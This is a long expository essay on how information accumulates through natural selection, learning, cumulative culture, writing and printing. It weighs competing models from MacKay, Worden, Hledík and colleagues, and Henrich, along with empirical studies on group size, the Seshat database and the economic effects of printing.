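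Suppose G is 10,000 and the genomes start at random. They have 5,000 good positions on average, with a standard deviation of 50. The better half averages about 5,040. If these individuals copied themselves, further progress would depend on new mutations, and MacKay found that the population would gain at most about one bit per generation. Sexual reproduction shuffles the parents' genes, a process called recombination. Offspring inherit the higher average but spread out around it almost as widely as before, so the next round of selection can add nearly as much as the first. The gain in each generation is proportional to the standard deviation, and so to √G. For a genome of 10⁸ bits, the size Worden assumes for humans, √G is 10,000.

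In his 2022 reply, Worden calls the assumption of additive fitness absurd. Whether a protein folds properly depends on how its amino acids fit together, so good positions are not interchangeable. Many cell processes need a chain of enzymes, and if one enzyme fails, the others are useless. Fitness is then more like a product than a sum, because a single zero makes the whole thing zero. Worden also objects that MacKay never properly defines the information he is counting.

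Worden supports his limit with an example. Suppose a fish evolves a new sense organ that takes 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20 per cent. No fish would get all 40 bits right by chance, so the organ evolves in ten stages of 4 bits, each raising fitness by 2 per cent. At the start of a stage, one fish in sixteen has the right combination. That combination takes about 130 generations to spread to half the population, so the ten stages take about 1,300 generations, and the species gains about 0.03 bits per generation. Worden sees no way for sex to speed up the spread.

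The example leaves out the effect of recombination because its stages happen one after another. Sex lets many variants spread at the same time, though it does not make any one of them spread faster. If a hundred independent variants, each raising fitness by 2 per cent, had all spread halfway through a population, individuals would typically differ from the average in fitness by only about 10 per cent. A species could easily sustain that much variation, and it would gain a hundred times as much as from one variant.

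The point about products is also weaker than it looks. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so if every variant multiplies fitness by a factor close to one, choosing the fittest half picks the same individuals as in an additive model. Worden's objection holds where parts are useless without each other, as they may be in the early evolution of a new organ.

### A bound that grows with the population

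Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, started by defining the information. They compare the possible results of evolution with selection to the possible results without it, using a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If an outcome *u* has probability ψ(*u*) with selection and φ(*u*) without it, the divergence is

D = Σ ψ(*u*) log₂ [ψ(*u*)/φ(*u*)].

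D is zero when selection makes no difference, and it grows as selection makes otherwise unlikely outcomes common. Suppose a position in the genome has two variants that would be equally likely without selection. If selection makes the better one certain, D is 1 bit. If selection makes it 90 per cent likely, D is 0.9 log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 log₂ 0.2, or 0.53 bits. At 60 per cent, D is 0.03 bits. When selection makes all the sequences that work equally likely and rules out the rest, D equals the functional information.

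We can apply the measure to the make-up of a whole population, to the genome of a random individual or to a trait such as height. The value for the trait can never exceed the value for the genome, which can never exceed the value for the population, so a limit on the population's value also limits the other two.

The cost of selection has a similar formula. If a share *x* of the population has a certain genotype, and *w* is that genotype's fitness divided by the average, then

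C = Σ *xw* log₂ *w*.

If half the population leaves no offspring and the other half leaves twice the average, C = ½ × 2 × log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

The proof considers every possible history of a population of N individuals. Each generation comes from a series of draws in which nature picks parents, N draws for asexual organisms and 2N when selection acts on both parents. Selection makes each draw differ from a random one by C bits. Added up, these differences give the total effect of selection on the population's history. That total covers both the state the population ends in and the route it took to get there, so the final state cannot account for more than all of it. The gain in each generation is therefore at most

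*k*NC bits,

where *k* is 1 without sex and 2 with it. When half of a population of 1,000 sexual organisms fails to breed, the old limit was about 1 bit and the new one is 2,000.

A species comes near the new limit only when selection on each gene is weak. If a single individual in a population of 100 has a useful variant and selection allows only that individual to breed, the variant takes over in one generation and the population gains log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. C is also 6.6, so the population gains one bit per unit of C, although the theorem would allow up to 100. The rest of the selection was wasted on dictating the parent of every member of the next generation, when a slight advantage over many generations could have raised the variant's chances with a much smaller total C. Hledík and colleagues say that Kimura and Worden found much lower limits because they left chance out of their models.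 In a finite population many variants spread or vanish by chance, and weak selection only has to change the odds.

### Does this settle the dispute?

MacKay's model is still valid under the new definition of information, but his way of counting information is not. In the first generation of the example, 40 more positions become good, which raises each position's chance of being good only from 50 to 50.4 per cent. Over all 10,000 positions, that adds less than half a bit. Later generations add much more. Once three-quarters of the positions are good, another generation adds about 35 good positions and about 55 bits, provided that recombination shuffles the genes thoroughly. The whole genome would improve from random to perfect in roughly 200 generations, gaining an average of 50 bits in each, which is of the same order as √G (100 here).

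Worden's limit therefore does not hold for all species. De Vladar and Barton had already written that the equality between cost and information holds very generally without sex but fails with recombination.

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Hledík and colleagues simulated a population of 40 with 1,000 genes, each of which had a good and a bad variant. Each good variant multiplied fitness by 1.01, so the model did not assume that fitness was additive. Selection kept 88 bits of information in a single trait, the number of good variants, using only 0.0012 bits per generation. Each gene contributed less than a tenth of a bit. But this trait has only 1,001 possible values, so it could never gain more than about 10 bits by a measure like Worden's, which is based on how far selection narrows the range of values. The 88-bit figure is larger because it is a divergence,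 which measures how improbable the result would be without selection.

The better measure depends on the purpose. Worden's is closer to the number of design decisions needed to describe an animal, while the divergence is closer to what selection has achieved.

The new bound is also an upper limit. Hledík and colleagues calculate that a population of 10,000 with a modest cost of selection could fill a tenth of the human genome with information in a million generations, but they add that this is unlikely to have happened. Some selection is strong and therefore wasteful, and changing conditions undo earlier gains. They do have evidence that the efficient case is common, since genetic surveys show that many traits depend on many genes with small effects. But these surveys cover variation in existing traits. They don't show that a new organ can evolve in the same way, so Worden's objection still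 has force there.

Estimates of how much information a genome can maintain have undergone a similar revision. Without recombination, selection can maintain roughly 1/*u* positions, where *u* is the mutation rate at each position, much as the error threshold implies. De Vladar and Barton put the maximum with free recombination as high as 1/*u*². At one error in 10⁸ bases, the limit is about 100 million bases without recombination and up to 10¹⁶ with it, which is far larger than any genome.

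In a 2007 post, Yudkowsky used the first figure to argue that the meaningful part of the human genome must fit into 25 megabytes. He then wrote a simulation to check this, and its results did not match. Another programmer's version suggested that the amount of information grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate. This puzzled Yudkowsky, but de Vladar and Barton give the same pattern for sexual species. Yudkowsky added a note advising readers not to cite his calculation.

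### Two million years of human evolution

Worden applied his limit to the human brain, which grew rapidly over about the past two million years. That is about 100,000 generations of 20 years each. At one point Worden gives 10,000, which would make each generation 200 years long. At one bit per generation, selection could have added 100,000 bits, or about 12 kilobytes, of new design. If most of that went to other organs, the brain's share was smaller.

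| Assumption | Bits per generation | Most that 100,000 generations could add |
|---|---|---|
| Worden's limit for four offspring per pair | 1 | About 12 kilobytes |
| Hledík and colleagues' example for humans | 600 | 7.5 megabytes |
| MacKay's √G for a genome of 10⁸ bits | 10,000 | 125 megabytes, more than the genome could hold |

If Worden is right, the human brain is mostly an enlarged primate brain. He estimates that animal brains gained at most about 10 million bits of design over the previous half a billion years, so 100,000 bits would add 1 per cent. People's abilities would come from having more of the same circuits and from what they learn with them. Still, 100,000 bits, or about 12 kilobytes, might change a brain considerably. For example, a genetic change that made the cells that produce neurons divide once more could double the number of neurons, and it would take very few bits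 to specify.

If MacKay is right, the speed of selection put almost no limit on how much the human brain could change. On his figures, selection could have rewritten the whole genome several times in two million years, but that doesn't mean it did. The brain might still have changed little, because useful mutations were scarce or because selection favoured other things. Finding out would require comparing human and ape genes. The bound that Hledík and colleagues proved removes Worden's reason for thinking that the brain's new design must be small, but gives no reason to think it is large.

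Worden also uses his limit against the view of Johan Bolhuis, Noam Chomsky and their colleagues that a single recent change in the brain made grammar possible. He supposes that the change needed 24 bits of new design and that about 8,000 people (2¹³) were breeding at the time. The chance that one of them had it was then 2¹³ × 2⁻²⁴, or one in 2,048, so he rejects the theory. But if each generation were a fresh set of 8,000 trials, the change would turn up about once in 2,048 generations, or 41,000 years, which is not very long in evolutionary time. The calculation also depends heavily on the 24 bits, and nobody knows how many bits such a change would need.

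### Brains that genes cannot spell out

Whichever limit is right, selection takes generations to add information, and it can also lose it. In *Evolutionary rates of information gain and decay in fluctuating environments*, Guttenberg (2021) simulated 200 organisms with 50-bit genomes. For 200 generations, selection favoured genomes that matched one target sequence, and then the target changed. Information about the first target decayed roughly exponentially after the switch, partly through mutation and partly because selection for the new target overwrote it. Larger populations gained new information faster and kept the old for longer. But no population could adapt through selection to an environment that changed within a single lifetime.

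Krakauer (2011), in *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization*, argues that the physics of error repair limits how fast information can pass from the environment into the genome, and that learning and inference can overcome this limit. For example, selection supplies a squirrel with a brain that can remember places, and the squirrel itself learns where it buried its nuts, so its genes don't need to encode the locations. The squirrel also learns from failures it survives, whereas selection works through lost offspring.

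Genes still have to build the brain, but the human genome is too small to hold a list of the brain's connections. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador made this argument in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019), and called the limit the genomic bottleneck. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and at least 10¹⁴ connections. Naming one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so listing 10¹⁴ connections would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The human genome has room for only about 6 × 10⁹ bits, roughly 600,000 times too few, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, so a full list would take some 60,000 bits, a tiny part of its genome.

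In larger animals, the genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain, such as which types of cell connect to which, and each rule is used many times. Zador thinks that most animal behaviour is nevertheless innate rather than learned. A colt, for example, can walk within hours of birth, too soon to have learned much. He thinks that, because of the bottleneck, evolution has had to produce compact rules for wiring a brain that works almost at once and learns the rest quickly.

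In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested whether such compression is possible. They trained artificial neural networks and used a much smaller "genome" network to generate their connection strengths. Even when the genome network was smaller by several orders of magnitude, the networks it generated could perform nearly as well before any further training as the fully trained originals. On harder tasks, the generated networks also adapted better to new problems. This shows that short rules can specify useful wiring, but not that real genomes use such rules, since artificial networks leave out most of how a brain develops.

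The figure of 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits is a capacity, and a real brain with repeated circuits needs fewer bits. The gap between genome and brain therefore cannot be used to estimate how much an animal learns.

### Five kinds of nervous system

Early nervous systems probably could not learn much, and some kinds of learning had to wait for changes in how neurons were connected. Andrew Barron, Marta Halina and Colin Klein traced these changes in *Transitions in cognitive evolution* (2023), the paper with the point about chromosomes and gene networks. They count a change as a transition if it alters what can evolve afterwards, and they propose five, each of which produced a new architecture, or pattern of information flow:

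- In a decentralised system, such as a jellyfish's nerve net, signals spread among neurons without meeting in one place.
- In a centralised system, signals from different parts of the body come together, so the animal can act as a whole.
- In a recurrent system, such as an insect's brain, signals also flow back to earlier stages, which lets the brain hold on to information and combine it with what comes next.
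- In a laminated system, many recurrent circuits work side by side and exchange results.
- In a reflective system, which they attribute to humans, the brain can change how information flows through it to suit the task.

Barron and colleagues think these architectures, like chromosomes, may have spread because of ordinary advantages. For example, feedback may have made a brain more efficient or less prone to failure. Information would then explain what the transitions led to, but not why they happened.

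Their account implies that adding neurons to one architecture should not give an animal the abilities of the next architecture. Biologists could look for exceptions among animals with unusually large or small brains. The account is also compatible with Worden's figure of 12 kilobytes, since changing the flow of information might need only a few new rules of growth.

*Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) treats cognition as a matter of degree rather than a set of separate kinds, and includes organisms without neurons. The slime mould *Physarum*, for example, is a single giant cell that spreads as a network of tubes. Tubes that carry a lot of fluid grow thicker, and in a maze this leaves a short path between sources of food. But when Solé and colleagues arranged natural and artificial systems by complexity, they found clusters with large gaps between them. They attribute the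 gaps to physical constraints, accidents of evolution and the limits of engineering. Such gaps could exist with or without sharp thresholds, so they don't settle whether cognition comes in separate kinds. The slime mould does show that information processing within a lifetime is older than nerves, which later made it faster and more precise.

### Ten bits a second

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister's *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025) estimates how fast people process information by counting the possibilities they choose between when they act. A fast typist writes 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character adds only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. A scrambled Rubik's cube has 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits. An expert who solves the cube blindfolded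 first studies it for about 5.5 seconds, which works out to about 12 bits a second. Other tasks gave similar results. The senses take in around a billion bits a second, a hundred million times as much.

At 10 bits a second, a person processes 100,000 bits in under three hours, while under Worden's limit selection needed two million years to add that much information to the species.

The comparison overstates how fast the brain learns, because Zheng and Meister measured how fast people act and take things in, not how much they remember. Someone awake for two-thirds of the first 20 years of life would process about 4 billion bits at that speed. If only one bit in a million left a lasting trace, the brain would still keep about 4,000 bits, against 1 bit for the whole species on Worden's limit. At that rate of retention, a single brain would be slower than selection on MacKay's figure of 10,000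 bits per generation. It would be faster only if it kept more than about one bit in 400,000. The claim that learning is faster than selection is therefore safe on Worden's figures and likely but unproven on MacKay's.

The figure of 10 bits a second may also understate how much the brain does. A typist's brain keeps the body upright and steers ten fingers while choosing letters, but the calculation counts only the letters. Zheng and Meister's figure is best read as the speed of deliberate choice in one task.

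Whichever of these figures is right, learning can change behaviour sooner than selection can. A rat that falls ill after eating a new food can avoid it the next day, while selection would need many deaths over many generations to build the same aversion into the species.

But the rat's pups inherit its ability to form such memories, not the memories themselves, which are lost when the rat dies. However many animals learn where to find food and water, the next generation has to learn it again. Learning can build up over generations only where animals learn from one another, and so have a culture.

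## What did language, writing and printing change?

Many animals have simple cultures. Young songbirds, for example, learn songs from adults, but their songs are about as elaborate as those of the previous generation. People add to what earlier generations worked out, until they depend on tools that nobody could have invented alone. Researchers call this cumulative culture. *The computational power of a human society* (Wolpert and Harper, 2024) illustrates how far it has gone with figures for population and energy use. When our species appeared about 300,000 years ago, it numbered roughly ten thousand, and each person used at most a few times the 2,000 kilocalories a day that a body needs. Today 8 billion people, with essentially the same mental abilities, each use 10,000 to 100,000 kilocalories a day.

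The size of a culture's stock of techniques depends on how many it adds and how many it loses. Suppose each generation invents *a* techniques and passes on a fraction *f* of those it already had. The stock stops growing when losses equal additions, at

K = *a* / (1 − *f*).

A culture that invents one technique per generation ends up with 10 techniques if it passes on 90 per cent of them each generation, and with 100 if it passes on 99 per cent. Going from 98 to 99 per cent doubles the number, from 50 to 100.

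*Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025) raises the question of whether humans had to be much better than other animals at learning from one another, or whether a small advantage could have made a large difference over many generations. Some researchers think the human mind made a sudden leap, such as gaining an innate ability to put phrases inside other phrases. The formula doesn't rule out a leap, but it shows that cumulative culture could have taken off without one.

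Language makes copying more accurate because a teacher can say which movements matter, while someone who only watches has to guess. It also lets people pass on knowledge of things not in front of them, such as where their grandparents found water in a drought. Laboratory studies support the link with accuracy. According to the review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, techniques are more likely to improve along a chain of participants who can teach or talk to each other.

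A technique is also more likely to survive when more people try to learn it. If a teacher's only apprentice has a one in ten chance of failing to master a technique, there is a one in ten chance that it will be lost when the teacher dies. With three such apprentices who succeed or fail independently, the chance is one in a thousand.

### Henrich's model and the Tasmanian toolkit

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich combined accuracy and numbers in one model. In Henrich (2004), *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, each of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most do worse than their teacher, typically by an amount α. A few do better, through luck or experiment, and β measures how widely the results spread. Henrich assumed that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. The best of N results from such a curve lies, on average,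 β(0.577 + ln N) above its peak. The peak is α below the teacher's skill, so from one generation to the next skill changes by

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

A skill improves only if the number of learners, N, is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577), where α/β measures how hard the skill is to copy. A skill with a ratio of 7 needs about 620 learners, one with a ratio of 8 about 1,700, and one with a ratio of 9 about 4,500. A group that shrinks from 4,000 learners to 800 can still improve the skill with a ratio of 7, but it will gradually lose the one with a ratio of 8, which it could improve before.

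Henrich's result resembles Eigen's error threshold, but copying errors in Eigen's calculation only wear down the master sequence, while in Henrich's model they also produce the improvements, so a wider spread of errors helps. Nobody in the model ever makes an exact copy, which means that culture can accumulate without anything that copies as faithfully as a gene.

Henrich built the model to explain what happened in Tasmania. People had reached it on foot by about 34,000 years ago, but rising seas cut it off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, Aboriginal Tasmanians used about 24 kinds of tool, while people on the mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, and one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then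 vanish from the record. Stone tools, which Henrich considers easier to learn to make, improved slightly. He estimated that about 800 of the island's 4,000 or so people were potential learners of any one skill, after leaving out children and the old and allowing for work divided between men and women.

Other archaeologists had suggested that Tasmanians gave up tools they no longer needed in a cold maritime climate. Henrich responded by pointing to the people of Tierra del Fuego, who lived further south and hunted similar animals but kept bows, nets, barbed spears, sewn capes and bone tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and were in contact with larger groups to the north.

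Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and the story. They argue that bone points are the only type of artefact that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. People made these points by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough, which is easier than much of what Tasmanians kept doing, such as weaving baskets and building boats. Henrich calls the boats crude, while Vaesen and colleagues call them seaworthy. There is also some doubt about fishing, the most famous loss. Fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, but Henrich himself mentions a proposal that the earlier bones came from the stomachs of seals.

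Vaesen and colleagues also object that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents, not from the best expert available. If everyone learned only from a parent, or copied the most common method, the effect of group size would disappear. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that Henrich had already covered this. If people copy the best expert a fraction *p* of the time and their parents otherwise, the formula is multiplied by *p*. Skill then changes more slowly, but the threshold stays the same unless *p* is zero. The evidence suggests that *p* is above zero. Aka foragers in central Africa told researchers that they learned most skills from their parents, yet young men learned to hunt elephants from great hunters. In another study from the Congo Basin, adults' food taboos did not match those of their parents.

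The comparisons between societies give Henrich less support. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other possible cause, such as the risk of food shortages. Only two found that larger populations had more complex tools. Henrich and colleagues answer that these studies counted the people in each group, while the theory is about how many people share information, which may include neighbouring groups. This is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test, since there are no records of who learned from whom in prehistory. Tasmania is therefore weak evidence that populations need a certain size to keep their skills. Henrich and colleagues themselves say that little depends on this one case.

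### Knots, paper planes and virtual medicines

Experimenters can control who learns from whom. Maxime Derex and his colleagues put 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 (Science News Explores, *Bigger groups make better tools*). Each student watched a video on how to make an arrowhead or a fishing net and then drew one in a computer game, 15 times in all. Larger groups did better, and small groups were much more likely to lose the ability to make the net, which was harder but earned more. Andersson and Read (2014) reanalysed the data in *Group size and cultural complexity* and concluded that larger groups did worse. Derex, Beugin and colleagues replied that the answer depends on whether one analyses groups or individuals. Sixteen people have more chances than two to produce one excellent net, even if the average member is no better. The best net probably matters more than the average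 one for a technique's survival, provided that others can copy it.

*Data from: Sociality influences cultural complexity* (Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues, 2021) describes two experiments that varied the number of teachers. In the first, people learned to use an image editor from the previous group of participants. Over ten laboratory generations, skill improved among those with five teachers but not among those with one. The second experiment began with trained experts in tying knots, and skill declined faster among learners with one teacher than among those with five. *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation* (Kempe and Mesoudi, 2014) reports a similar result with jigsaw puzzles. People who saw three earlier attempts at a puzzle improved on them over the generations, but people who saw only one did not.

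An experiment with paper planes gave the opposite result. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) had 543 students build planes, either alone or after looking at one, two or four planes from the previous generation. Over eight generations, flights became 1.21 metres longer when each student saw one earlier plane. They did not improve significantly when students saw two or four, although the best of four planes flew further than a single plane did. Students who saw more planes copied them less accurately, perhaps because they could not keep so many designs in mind.

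The difference is probably due to how much the learners could ignore. Muthukrishna and colleagues told participants how well each teacher had scored, and most chose to study only one teacher's knots. Fay and colleagues made everyone look at every plane, including the bad ones. So more teachers seem to help when learners can identify the best one and concentrate on that person. This is easier with knots than with medicines, whose effects may take weeks to appear. *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions* notes that techniques improve more slowly when their results are noisy or delayed.

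A group can also be too well connected. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, asked groups of six to invent a virtual medicine by combining ingredients. Medicines could be improved along two lines, and the best ones required discoveries from both. In some groups, everyone saw everyone else's results after each of 72 trials. These groups quickly settled on one line, and none completed both. Other groups worked as three pairs, with a member occasionally visiting another pair. They improved more slowly at first, but seven of the twelve groups completed both lines and then combined them.

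Miyagawa and colleagues estimate that humans had the capacity for language at least some 90,000 years before cave art, ornaments and new kinds of tool multiplied in Europe, about 45,000 years ago. It is unclear why the change came so late. Adam Powell and his colleagues proposed that populations had grown large enough to sustain more complex skills. But Vaesen and colleagues point to newer genetic estimates that put Europe's population at a historic low at the time. Derex and Boyd suggest that separate groups came into contact and combined what each had developed. Raw materials began to travel longer distances at about that time, which fits this suggestion, but contact would also have enlarged the pool of learners, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

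### Records outside the brain

People lose skills that they hold only in memory unless they keep using or teaching them. *Use it or lose it* modelled Neanderthals who depended on wildfires to light their campfires, and found that they lost the practice more often than they kept it. The outcome depended critically on how fast they forgot. In the earlier formula, forgetting lowers *f*, and a culture can raise it again by practising more, teaching more or keeping records.

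External memory consists of records kept outside the brain, from tallies to digital files. *Cultural Evolutionary Tipping Points in the Storage and Transmission of Information* (Bentley and O'Brien, 2012) traces it back to cave art and ornaments, and treats it as the second of three turning points, after language and before machines that process information. Writing made external memory far more precise. A debt recorded on a clay tablet stays the same, while the lender's memory of it may fade or shift in the lender's favor. Readers can learn from people who live far away or died centuries ago, so they have more teachers even if the population doesn't grow. People can also check a written copy against its original and correct it, which they cannot do with a story they heard once.

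Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Computational foundations of the human world*, add that external memory saves work. When a society has recorded the answer to a problem, people don't have to solve it again. Mesopotamian scribes, for example, could look up products in multiplication tables instead of working them out.

A record is useful only to people who can read it, so writing still depends on teaching. The last known inscription in Egyptian hieroglyphs dates from AD 394, and for about 1,400 years afterwards nobody could read the texts that remained on temple walls. Writing itself can also disappear. Greeks stopped writing after their palaces collapsed around 1200 BC and began again some four centuries later with a different script. This makes it hard to count writing as a tipping point under Bentley and O'Brien's definition, which requires the change to be irreversible.

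Some knowledge is also hard to write down. Henrich describes how people in Tierra del Fuego made a bone-tipped arrow in 14 steps with seven tools. A text could list the steps, but a reader would still need practice to learn to straighten gnarled wood. Writing was most useful for things easily put into words and numbers, such as debts, laws and observations of the sky. It did much less to preserve the skills in Henrich's model.

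### Societies as computers

Wolpert and Harper go further and treat a whole society as a computer. It takes in materials, energy and information from its surroundings, processes them according to what its members have learned, and acts on the surroundings. Its occupations are the programs. A baker's trade, for example, is a set of instructions for turning flour into bread and for dealing with millers and customers. They also treat the natural environment as a computer, made up of interacting ecological processes. A society has to extract enough energy from the environment to keep running, and it can use any surplus to grow.

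They see this as an ongoing major transition in which culture stores information alongside DNA. They attribute human success above all to symbolic language, which writing and digital computers later amplified. Their account combines information and energy, as does Alemi's loop, in which better processing brings in more energy.

Wolpert and Harper propose to measure a society's complexity by the number and variety of its occupations. This is practical because census takers and tax collectors often recorded people's trades. But a court with forty kinds of ceremonial attendant would score higher than one with four, whether or not the extra attendants did anything useful. We can learn from occupations how many programs a society runs, but little about what each one achieves. Wolpert and Harper call their paper exploratory, and for now it offers a way of describing societies more than evidence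 about what made them grow.

Hamilton, Wolpert, Harper and colleagues ask how hard it is for a society to reach a decision. They distinguish between where information is held and where the computation takes place. In an election, millions of voters hold the information, but one commission adds up the votes. In a market, buyers and sellers hold the information and also do the computation, by trading until prices settle. A plan that would make everyone better off doesn't help if working it out takes too much time or too many messages.

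Communication gets harder as a group grows because the number of pairs who might need to talk to each other rises faster than the number of people. Thirty people form 435 pairs, while 11,111 people form about 62 million. If those 11,111 people form a hierarchy in which each superior has ten subordinates, they need only 11,110 links, and an order gets from top to bottom in four steps. But everything the ruler learns has to pass through ten people, who must summarise and leave things out. Records help them do this without losing track. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that growing societies repeatedly reorganised themselves for reasons like these. Hunter-gatherer bands of a few dozen people managed with little hierarchy, farming communities of hundreds often had two levels, and city-states of thousands had many more. This pattern fits their idea, but they have not yet turned it into a model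 that predicts when a society should add another level.

### A threshold in the Seshat database

In an earlier study, *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, Shin, Price and colleagues (2020) looked for such a pattern in Seshat, a database of past societies' features recorded in a standard form. Seshat covers hundreds of states and smaller societies on several continents over thousands of years. The team used nine measures. Some described scale, such as population, territory and the size of the capital. Others described how a society handled information and exchange, such as its writing, kinds of text and money.

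Shin and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds measures that tend to rise and fall together. Their nine measures largely do, and this shared rise accounts for about three-quarters of the variation between societies. They found two thresholds in the remaining variation. Small societies developed mainly by growing in scale. At a certain size, the Scale Threshold, this growth slowed and improvements in information and money became more important. Societies that passed a second point, the Information Threshold, started to grow in scale again. Shin and colleagues suggest that this helps to explain why societies in the Americas developed differently from those in Eurasia and Africa. They suggest it also helps to explain why some states collapsed without an obvious external cause, since a state that outgrew its ability to process information might have become unmanageable.

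This is the best evidence so far that information limited the growth of societies, because it concerns the order of events and not only whether large states usually have writing. But it doesn't show that writing caused the later growth. A state that became richer through trade or better harvests could have afforded more scribes first and a larger army later. Neighbouring societies also copied one another, so hundreds of cases amount to far fewer independent tests.

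Societies without writing leave less evidence of everything, so gaps in the record are a particular danger for a study of writing and social complexity, even when researchers handle them carefully. In 2021 *Nature* retracted a different study based on Seshat, about belief in moralising gods, after critics showed that it had counted missing evidence as evidence of absence.

Wolpert, who also took part in the Seshat study, sees a further limit in measures of this kind. He and Harper compare them to ranking digital computers as strong, moderate or weak without identifying what any of them is computing.

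### Cheap books and growing cities

Writing stored information, but copying it by hand remained slow. Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable metal type in Mainz, Germany, around 1450. In *Charting the "Rise of the West"* (2009), Eltjo Buringh and Jan Luiten van Zanden estimated how many manuscripts and printed books were produced. They calculated the number of manuscripts from those that survive, allowing for losses, and the number of printed books by multiplying the number of editions by the likely print run.

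| Period | Books produced in western Europe |
|---|---|
| Twelfth century | 0.8 million manuscripts |
| Fourteenth century | 2.7 million manuscripts |
| Fifteenth century | 5 million manuscripts |
| 1454 to 1500 | 12.6 million printed books |
| Sixteenth century | About 217 million printed books |
| Eighteenth century | About 980 million printed books |

In 1550, printers produced about 3 million books, more than scribes had made in the entire fourteenth century. Book prices fell by about two-thirds between 1450 and 1500. But manuscript output had grown sixfold between the twelfth and fifteenth centuries, as universities and townspeople bought more books, so the press sped up growth that was already under way. These totals count copies rather than different works, and most of the increase came from more copies of the same texts rather than new content.

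Economists looking at national figures had trouble finding any effect of printing on growth. In *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011), Jeremiah Dittmar looked at cities instead. More than 200 European cities had a press by 1500. Dittmar compared cities that adopted printing in the fifteenth century with otherwise similar cities that did not, allowing for advantages such as ports and universities. Incomes are poorly recorded for this period, so he used population as a sign of prosperity. Between 1500 and 1600, the populations of the printing cities grew 60 per cent faster. If a city without a press grew by 30 per cent over the century, a similar city with one would have grown by about 48 per cent.

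Printers might have chosen cities that were about to prosper anyway. Dittmar found that cities with early presses had not been growing faster beforehand, which counts against this, but printers might still have predicted which cities would grow. He therefore used distance from Mainz as an instrument, meaning something that affects whether a city got a press but has no other connection with its later growth. Gutenberg's associates kept most of the technique secret, especially how to cast type, so the first printers spread outwards from Mainz, and nearby cities were more likely to get a press early. Dittmar found that the part of printing's spread explained by this distance also predicts city growth. When he measured distance from Venice, Amsterdam, London or Wittenberg instead, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

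He also argued that the benefits stayed local because books were heavy and expensive to transport, and because cities with presses attracted merchants, teachers and other people who used books. Printers sold manuals of commercial arithmetic and bookkeeping, which taught skills merchants could use at once.

The instrument relies on the assumption that closeness to Mainz brought no other advantage after 1500. The tests with other cities make this more plausible but don't prove it. A bigger limitation is that the study compares cities with each other. If a printing city grew by drawing people away from a city without a press, the gap between them would widen while Europe's total urban population stayed the same. Dittmar's study is good evidence that printing helped the cities that had it, but weaker evidence that it made Europe as a whole grow faster.

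### Printing without an industrial revolution

China had printing long before Europe. Chinese printers were carving pages into wooden blocks by about the eighth century, and the oldest dated printed book, a copy of the *Diamond Sutra*, is from 868. Bi Sheng made movable type from baked clay in the 1040s. In Korea, monks printed a Buddhist book with metal type in 1377, nearly eighty years before Gutenberg's Bible. Neither country had an industrial revolution in the centuries that followed. Europe's alphabet can hardly be the whole explanation, even if it suited movable type better than a script with thousands of characters, because woodblocks were cheap too and China had a large book trade.

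The Inca empire is a counterexample to the claim that a large state needs writing. In the early sixteenth century it governed perhaps 10 million people and had tens of thousands of kilometres of roads, without writing in the usual sense. Its officials kept records on khipus, sets of knotted cords in which the type and position of a knot stood for a number. The empire therefore supports the weaker claim that a large state needs some kind of external memory. This claim is more plausible but also easier to satisfy, because almost any state that lasted long enough to tax people must have kept count somehow. To be worth testing, it would have to specify how much record keeping a state of a given size needs.

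Sustained growth in income per person began in Britain only in the late eighteenth century, more than three hundred years after Gutenberg. This delay makes printing's effect on growth hard to isolate, because Europe also acquired overseas empires, stronger states, new crops and coal-fired engines in those centuries, and any of these could have contributed. Printing may still have contributed despite the delay, since people had to learn to read before cheap books could do much for them.

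Many economic historians argue that a medium's effects depend on institutions and science. A press can print astronomical tables or horoscopes, so its effects depend on whether readers are free to dispute what they read, whether they test it, and whether they can profit from a useful discovery. Wolpert and Harper mention both Joel Mokyr, who traces modern growth to the spread of practical, experimental science, and the school of economists who emphasise the rules that govern exchange and production. Printing probably helped science by giving distant readers identical tables and diagrams to check, but China's experience suggests that printing alone did not produce science. Derex and Boyd's experiment hints at another possible factor. Europe's rival states and scattered presses may have worked like its partly connected groups, which preserved different lines of thought long enough to combine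 them, but nobody has tested this.

The reply fits the evidence well. Having a press made a difference among Dittmar's cities, which shared much of their culture and many of their institutions, while printing had different results in Europe and China, where institutions differed. But this makes information one cause among several, and the effect of printing depends on conditions that printing did not create. Wolpert and Harper would bring those conditions back into the theory by treating institutions as part of how a society processes information. That makes the theory more complete but harder to refute, since a defender could count almost any reason for Britain's success as a difference in information processing.

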